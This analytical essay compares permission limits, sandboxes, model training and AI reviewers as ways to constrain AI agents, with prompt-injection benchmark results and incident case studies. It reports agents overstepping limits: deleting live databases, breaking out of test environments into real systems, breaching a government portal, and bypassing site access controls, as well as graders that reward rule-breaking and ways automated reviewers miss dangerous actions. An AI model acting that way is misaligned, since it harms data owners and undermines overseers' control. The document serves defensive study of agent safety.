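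Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing injected instructions. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, while success on the ordinary tasks rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. The progress summaries probably explain much of the rise, because success dropped considerably when the researchers removed them. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

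Most of the remaining successful attacks came from one injection, which asked the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time because the tool for opening pages only reads data, so that tool stayed available. The support agent has the same weakness. AgenTRIM would label its payment lookup low-risk by default because the lookup changes nothing, but this is the tool that leaks the customer list. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading medical or confidential records can be high-risk, and they let organisations change the labels. But labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduced task success in their tests.

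Attack rates also measure only part of what permissions do. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the damage agents cause, points out that a successful attack may produce an incorrect draft or delete a company's files. A limit that reduced the damage from deleted files to an incorrect draft would be very valuable, but it wouldn't change the attack rate.

AgenTRIM's second model can also make mistakes. Other harnesses use written rules instead. In Jin, Jiao and Tong's *Agentao* (2026), the model proposes a call, and the harness allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The harness first refuses any call that fails its fixed safety checks and, in read-only mode, any call that would make a change. It then applies the restrictions for the current run, the organisation's rules and the defaults for the chosen mode, in that order. Because the restrictions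 for the run come first, a broad permission in a later rule can't override them.

A call that matches no rule goes ahead unless its tool requires confirmation. A strict least-privilege system would refuse that call. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, and the protection depends on how complete the rules are.

Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in where to put such checks. Checks near the model have more context but are easier to bypass than checks near the data, which can often identify only who holds the credential.

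### When nobody knows what the task will need

The table for the support agent was possible because its job has four steps. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as an example of a request that states a goal but no limits a machine could check. A coding agent's job is even less predictable. To fix one failing test, it may need to read any file in the project, install a package or run a program it has just written. Goel treats shell access as essential for such an agent, and a shell command can do nearly anything the account is allowed to do.

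If permissions are too narrow, the agent can't do its work, and a developer in a hurry will widen them. Access also grows without anyone deciding to expand it. An agent approved to read calendars may later gain an email tool, so Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

One response is to ask a person each time the agent needs a new permission. But frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically or to choose an option that remembers their approval, which gives the agent broad access again.

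Another option is to have a model write the permissions for each task. Conseca, a research system, does this, and AuthBench tests how well models choose a minimal set of permissions, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). The model that writes the policy should see the user's request and nothing an attacker could have written. That is feasible when an employee asks an agent to summarise a web page, but harder for the support agent, whose request is a customer's ticket that an attacker could have written. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request can produce permissions that are too wide.

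Some developers give up part of their agents' flexibility. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of agent products. Nine controlled the data and tools that agents could use, and eight limited the tools or how agents could use them. One participant's agent had become a "predefined workflow" rather than a fully adaptable agent. A predefined workflow makes permissions easy to write but removes much of the reason to use an agent.

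I would not take this objection as a reason to abandon limits on open-ended agents.

A company can remove permissions that no version of a task would need, even when nobody can list the ones it does need. In Goel's third scenario, the agent lost permissions of this kind but kept its shell, and it still finished every run.

### When harmless calls combine

Precise permissions for each call can still allow a harmful sequence of calls, like the lookup and email in Snyk's lesson. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) reports an example observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so the agent publishes the key by carrying out both requests.

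A fixed rule must either block publishing, which stops the agent from doing its job, or allow it, which leaks the key. Adam and colleagues therefore want a new policy for each call that takes account of what has happened so far. If the copied file contains a key, the policy for the next call can hide that file or cut off the network. Hiding the file lets the agent publish the rest of the project.

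To enforce such a policy, the system must know what each tool really does, and a tool's description may be wrong or incomplete. Their design has three parts:

1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network.
2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each of those operations, and the analysis checks that none is missing.
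3. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the listed effects with the policy. It refuses the call or sends the tool's sandboxes the limits for that call.

The code analysis alone would be too strict because it can establish that a tool writes files, but not which file it will write each time. The small sandboxes have access to the actual file name when the tool runs.

Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. One was the GitHub case, in another a file tool secretly reported its usage over the network, and in the third the agent saved a key in the wrong folder. A single sandbox with fixed rules blocked the misplaced key but also blocked a change the user wanted, and it missed both leaks. Code analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but blocked some legitimate work. The combined design allowed all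 three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones.

Six cases show that the design can work, but the test left out the hardest part, which is deciding the policy for each call. The prototype assumes that an oracle, an outside source that is always right, supplies that policy. In practice, someone or something has to recognise that a particular file in a particular project must not go to GitHub. Controlling combined calls therefore depends on solving the earlier problem of writing permissions for a task that is still unfolding. The design also requires tool developers to change their code. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and its analysis can't follow what happens inside a database or a web service.

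The support agent's narrow permissions alone prevent many bad combinations of actions. Reading a payment and sending an email are much less dangerous together when the payment and the address belong to the same customer. But suppose the agent must also read internal fraud notes to decide whether a refund is due. It may read the notes and write to the customer, but it must not put the notes in the reply. Limits on each tool can't express that rule, so some designs track where data came from.

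Surapani and colleagues call this the least satisfied of their seven requirements. They found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent combines to what its original task requires. Several agents can also hold a combination of permissions that none holds alone, for instance when one can read the fraud notes and another can email customers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage by analysing the permissions of all a company's agents together.

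## The case for training the model and supervising its actions

Suppose a customer asks the support agent to delete her old account, but the company has two in her name, an empty duplicate and one that holds five years of orders. Even a token that covers only her records would permit either deletion. People who favour training and supervision argue that only something that understands the request can tell the correct deletion from the harmful one.

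Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several real cases of this kind, adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Either command would have been fine if the user had specifically asked for it.

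Fixed rules also block useful work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new ability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Judgement can handle requests that nobody foresaw, whether it comes from the agent's own model, a person who approves its actions, or a second model that reviews them.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

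Developers train models to treat instructions in a web page or file as information, then test the models by attacking them. The published attack success rates are now often very low, but they depend heavily on the test.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents. Anthropic reports results on it for Claude Opus 4.7, and its June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, gives Fable 5's rate in coding tests. The most direct comparison between companies comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test its models and OpenAI's in July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results. In the table, auto mode is Anthropic's automatic reviewer and Auto-review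 is OpenAI's.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan | 1 | Not after a failure | About 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan | 100 | Yes | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no reviewer | Trajectory Labs | 10 in each of 72 scenarios | No | 0.09% on average |
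| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 10 in each of 72 scenarios | No | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reviewer | Trajectory Labs | 10 in each of 72 scenarios | No | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | Trajectory Labs | 10 in each of 72 scenarios | No | 5.83% |

In the Trajectory Labs test, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack before auto mode did anything, so the zero was probably due mostly to training. The reviewer made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not revise them for the models it tested, though a determined attacker would. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic has released newer models since then, including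 Fable 5.2 in November.

The agent's working environment matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A coding result therefore may not apply to an agent that clicks through web pages or answers tickets.

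### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can open a hundred tickets with the support agent almost for free, and only one needs to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is still about 10%.

Even a perfect test result does not rule this out. If the true success rate were 0.4% and the attempts were independent, all 720 attempts would fail about 6% of the time. An attacker who then made 100 attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

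Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. In the graphical-interface test, a 17.8% success rate on one attempt would have risen to 98% after 20 independent attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200, presumably because no attack worked in some scenarios. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same message, so any published rate should be reported with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

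A low rate is still useful because it makes attacks take more effort, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. It also protects well against a stray line in a forwarded email, because nobody is rewriting that line until it works. But whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much damage one success could do. A company might accept that rate for an agent that drafts replies but not for one that can export the customer database.

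### Asking a person first

Claude Code originally relied on users for this judgement. It could read files freely but needed their approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up, a problem known as approval fatigue. By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. Better evidence comes from a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through a coding session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working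 on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would, but that less easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. NVIDIA says in its sandboxing guidance that a harness must never reuse an approval, because permission for a harmless change could also cover a malicious one later. But asking every time produces more of the prompts that people stop reading.

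A sandbox makes NVIDIA's rule more practical by leaving fewer actions to approve. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It may also help to ask users to approve whole plans rather than individual actions. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, which could explain some of the difference, but a person can judge a plan against what they wanted.

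The alternative is to let the agent work and interrupt it when it goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more often. The objection is that an agent acts faster than a person can intervene. At PocketOS, a software company, an agent deleted data in nine seconds. Requiring prior approval gives the person time by making the agent wait, but according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the person then becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once.

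### Asking a second model

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to keep checking an agent's actions without interrupting the user. In August 2026, the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Most file reads and all edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A separate call to a language model reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

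The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks the same information again, reasoning before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because they can contain injected instructions. Anthropic also tried a reviewer that received only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

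Anthropic uses a separate filter that scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. Goel's content filter left half the runs unsafe, but Anthropic doesn't rely on its filter alone. An attack succeeds only if the injected instruction gets past the filter, the agent follows it and the reviewer accepts the resulting action.

Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of actions:

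| Actions | Result | Quick step alone | Both steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure matters most because it comes from real misbehaviour, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

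In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's history on the server. Such errors are a problem for the view that judgement should come first, because its supposed advantage over a fixed rule was working out what the user meant.

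Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse during long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that testers stopped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project and its data.

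Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios where permissions for managing software systems were ambiguous. Many of those actions were edits to files inside the project, which aren't sent to the reviewer, so it can't judge them. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and undo them later, but a project file may also control a live system. The test deliberately used unclear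 cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It does show how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

### When the agent oversteps without an attacker

The agent's own judgement can fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
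- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It obtained data that the owner had restricted to people with a token or a paid account.
- It got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified them and reports that the known cases had minimal effects. A filter for injected text wouldn't have helped, because the agent was pursuing its assigned task.

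Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than several incidents from cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment gave Claude models access to the internet and they broke into real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In all these tests the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents don't measure how often an ordinary Claude agent oversteps.

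In its September assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The support agent could make the same errors if it mistook a live customer record for a test record, or deleted a record that blocked a refund.

Training may be reducing the problem. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than its predecessor to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity during its behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts,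 the analysis linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that effect, a good result in a controlled test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in real use.

### What each side concedes

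Anthropic supplements its reviewer with fixed rules. Before the reviewer sees an action, Claude Code checks it against any rules that forbid it or require a prompt, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its containment article, it recommends limiting the agent's environment first and shaping the model's behaviour second.

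The test incidents also led to fixed limits. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Supporters of fixed limits also make concessions. Anthropic accepts in its containment article that the model's defences must compensate where no limit on the environment is available. In Adam and colleagues' design, a model or a person would still have to supply the policy for each call. The case of the customer with two accounts also needs judgement, because no token can show which account she meant. The agent, a reviewer or an employee has to notice the ambiguity and ask her.

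## Over-broad tool calls: who should limit what a query can return or delete?

Suppose an employee asks the support agent how many customers renewed their subscriptions last month. The database can count the renewals between two dates and return the total in one row, without exposing any customer's record to the agent.

The model may write a much broader query that requests the whole subscriptions table, either to identify which column records a renewal or to count the rows itself. Such a query has no filter for last month and no row limit. The agent's token can read everything, so the database returns all 200,000 rows, one for each customer.

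The harness then resends the rows to the model provider with each later call. At 50 tokens a row (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes), the table comes to 10 million tokens, so the harness may cut the result short or save it to a file. If it cuts the result short, the model may count only part of the table and give the employee a wrong number. The harness and the tool server may each log the rows, and a later tool call can copy some of them into an email or a note. The employee sees only a number, but the company now has copies of customer data that it may not protect as well as the database.

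A deletion can go wrong in the same way. Without a filter, a command meant to remove one duplicate record removes every record in the table. The database returns only a count of the deleted rows, so a cap on returned rows doesn't prevent the loss.

### Why a cap on each call is not enough

The simplest limit on reading is a cap on the rows that one call can return. With a cap of 100, the agent gets 100 rows of the subscriptions table and has to find another way to answer the question. Ideally it asks the database for a count, but it can also keep requesting the next 100 rows. Programs routinely fetch long results in pages like this, so the calls wouldn't look unusual.

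At 100 rows a call, an agent needs 2,000 calls to copy the whole 200,000-row table. If the tool server allows 100 calls a minute, that takes 20 minutes.

The company therefore also needs a cumulative quota, a limit on the total over a longer period. The quota has to allow ordinary work, which takes 3,000 rows a day if the agent handles 300 tickets and reads ten rows for each. With that quota, copying the table takes 67 days instead of 20 minutes, which gives the company far more time to notice. But a misguided export could use up the day's quota in 18 seconds and leave the agent unable to help more customers until the next day. Adding a smaller quota for each ticket would reduce that risk.

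The database or tool server should track the quota for each credential, because an agent can get round a per-conversation quota by opening new conversations. Counting customers may work better than counting rows, since 500 rows from one customer's payment history could be normal, but one row from each of 500 customers is probably an export.

Slowing an export also makes supervision more useful. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation. If such a monitor took a minute to react to the 20-minute export, the agent would have 10,000 rows, or 5% of the table. The same monitor would react too late to stop a deletion that takes one call. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and still advises human approval for consequential actions.

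### Limits in the database and the tool server

Other controls restrict which rows a query can reach or what it can do to them. They affect reading and deleting quite differently.

| Control | A query for all 200,000 rows | A command to delete the whole table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only role | Succeeds | Fails |
| Row-level rule for one customer | Returns that customer's rows | Deletes at most that customer's rows, with an exception described below |
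| Time limit of five seconds | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| 100 rows a call and 3,000 a day | Would take 67 days | Succeeds, unless the limits also count deleted rows |
| One function that counts renewals | The agent can't make this query | The agent can't give this command |
| Separate backup | Succeeds | Succeeds, but the company can restore the data |

A role is a set of permissions that the database attaches to an account. Counting renewals only requires reading data, so an agent with a read-only role can still do that task but cannot delete data through that account.

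With a row-level rule, the database adds its own filter to every query, such as "only this customer's rows". A query that the model wrote without a filter then reaches only those rows. But PostgreSQL, a widely used database, exempts administrators and normally the table's owner from these rules, and doesn't apply them to a command that empties a whole table. The agent therefore needs an ordinary account without permission to run that command. A row-level rule works well for a ticket about one customer's payments, but it would make the renewals query count only that customer's renewals.

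Time limits mainly protect the database from slow queries that hold up other users. They do little to protect the data, because a database can often read 200,000 short rows or empty a table in less than a second.

A narrow function in the tool server fits the renewals question best. It takes two dates and returns a number, so the model can't turn it into a data export by writing a bad request. But a developer has to write another function when someone asks for renewals by region.

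A view, which is a saved query that the agent can use like a table, can avoid some of that work. Here it could list the number of renewals by month and region, without any names. The agent could run any query against the view, provided its account couldn't read the underlying table. The view should leave out groups below a minimum size, because very small groups can still reveal individuals. If a region has only one customer, a count of one shows that this customer renewed.

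An agent that has to delete data needs other protection. The tool server can run the deletion inside a transaction, a set of changes that become permanent only when the server commits them. If the command deletes 200,000 rows when the limit is one, the server cancels the transaction and the rows remain. Another option is a soft delete, which hides the data and removes it only after a waiting period. Unlike a row limit, a soft delete also helps when the agent deletes a single record but it's the wrong one.

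### PocketOS and the token for domain names

The best-documented deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the live database.

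Reports conflict over which key the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Railway, who were both directly involved, say it was a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token had, in effect, an administrator's power. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but that the PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

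Both accounts can be right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging should have protected the live database. But if the domains belonged to the live service, the token needed access to production, and a program using it could apparently have deleted the volume there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway offered more detailed permissions through OAuth, but these were for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

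Railway also had a tool server for agents, promoted the day before, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. It made no difference here because the agent called Railway's general API directly, using the token it had found. Narrow functions protect data only if the agent has no broader route to the same data.

A domain-only token would certainly have prevented the deletion, so this case favours limits on permissions. A sandbox might also have prevented it by hiding the file with the token or blocking connections to Railway, but coding agents often need to read project files and contact a hosting company. The case counts most against relying on the model. Crane was using Anthropic's then-flagship model, with explicit rules against destructive actions, and says that Cursor advertised guardrails against them. A second model might have noticed that nobody had asked for a deletion, but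 only if it had reviewed the request before it was sent.

Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its mistake whether or not the account is true.

### How PocketOS got its data back

Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane found that they had disappeared with the database. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

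Railway recovered the deleted data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. Many retellings rely only on Crane's first post and so describe the loss as permanent. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

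The missing safeguard was a way to undo deletions made through Railway's API. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted from its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, but erased them immediately if they were deleted through the API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that API deletions were permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This protects customers whose tokens are still too broad, as long as somebody notices the deletion within two days.

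In October 2026, the production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a newspaper's report that Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human error, "not AI", and said that the main problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the whole season again. A working backup would have saved the edit whichever explanation is right.

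### Replit and the live databases of July 2026

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based software development platform, reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, writes that the agent admitted to running commands without authorisation and to "panicking" when queries came back empty. That explanation deserves the same doubt as the one at PocketOS. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still change the live database. Switching its account to a read-only role during the freeze would have enforced it. A process sandbox wouldn't have helped if it allowed the agent its normal database connection.

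On 13 July 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, for sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests, which emptied the users table and the tables linked to it when they cleaned up. The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one, so the tests deleted live data.

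A developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's database and let it run commands by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, relays the account from the developer's Reddit post. The agent used a program that compares versions of a database's structure. The program needs a scratch database, which it wipes before it starts, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The program reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 product entries. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other copies.

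Lemos's case is only partly the agent's failure, because a person who ran the same tests with the same settings would presumably have emptied the same tables. Better judgement could still have helped, since a careful engineer might have checked the address first. A second model would have had little reason to object if it saw only a command to run the tests. But in the website case, the agent's own command contained the live address, so a reviewer that recognised it could have blocked the call.

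Permissions would have been more reliable in both cases. If the agent has a password only for a test database, it gets an error when it uses the wrong address. Isolation can also work if the sandbox blocks the live database's address, but a sandbox that only restricts file access would not have prevented either loss. Antipov also recommends read-only access by default and human approval before any command that changes a database's structure or deletes data.

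### Where a sandbox would have been enough

Isolation works best against an agent that deletes files on the machine it runs on. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two other developers who reported such losses with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost nearly all the files on a Mac. Joey Kudish's agent finished its task, then began an unrequested clean-up and deleted files from the home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. Kudish recovered them from backups.

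OpenAI investigated a handful of these reports. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions mostly happened when the user had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor the automatic reviewer switched on. The model tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the home directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have blocked that deletion, but it would not have protected PocketOS's data, which was on another company's computers.

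OpenAI had found a related problem in tests before the release. Ticong describes an internal case in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others, possibly along with unsaved work. Nothing limited the approval to the three names. A tool that accepted only those names would have returned an error. OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in this respect.

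The evidence for some other deletions is much weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 a developer alleged Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

### What the OpenAI agent did at the Medicare portal

The best-known case of an agent taking data with no attacker involved happened in Australia. At about 4 or 5 am Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

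OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI's email to the government says the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of the server's program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file.

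In the Medicare hack, the agent broke into a statistics service and took some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had obtained patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any continuing access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing.

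Unlike in the renewals query, the agent in this incident had no token for the portal, so OpenAI had no permissions to narrow. The failure was in the portal, whose server should have refused instructions from a public page. That limit is still on the data's side, but the agent's operator can't rely on every website to have it.

OpenAI could have prevented the breach by keeping the agent off the live internet. A list of approved sites might have failed, as it did for Cowork, because the portal was a sensible site for this research and could easily have been included. Training might also have helped, especially since this agent lacked the usual safeguards.

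A similar case from the same month shows how training can go wrong. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. OpenAI hasn't named the website, so this may not be part of the Medicare incident. The site blocked the model's first request, and the model then got around its access controls. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in the model's written reasoning, but it continued.

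Another model graded the task and marked some of the resulting answers correct. If a grader accepts answers that a model got by breaking a rule, training can make the model more likely to break the rule again. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks this may have contributed to another OpenAI incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

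### Whether agents delete more than they take

In the cases above, deletion is much more common than extraction. At least six people or companies reported that an agent had deleted their data, not counting the Swedish edit or the Reddit post that has disappeared. Both clear extractions came from OpenAI's research and testing.

That doesn't show that deletion is the more common failure, because deletions are far easier to notice. Crane learned of the loss almost at once. The Medicare portal kept working after the breach, and OpenAI documented the incident almost two months later, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first noticed the email the next day. When an agent fetches 200,000 rows to answer a question about renewals, the problem is even harder to notice, because the query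 is valid and the employee gets an answer.

The larger collections of incidents don't settle the matter. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That is good evidence that such damage doesn't depend on attackers, but calculating a failure rate would also take the number of agents that worked normally. Cyera also sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to look for alarming cases and to define damage broadly. Even a neutral collector would find more deletions than cases of agents reading too much data unnoticed, because people are more likely to post about a lost database.

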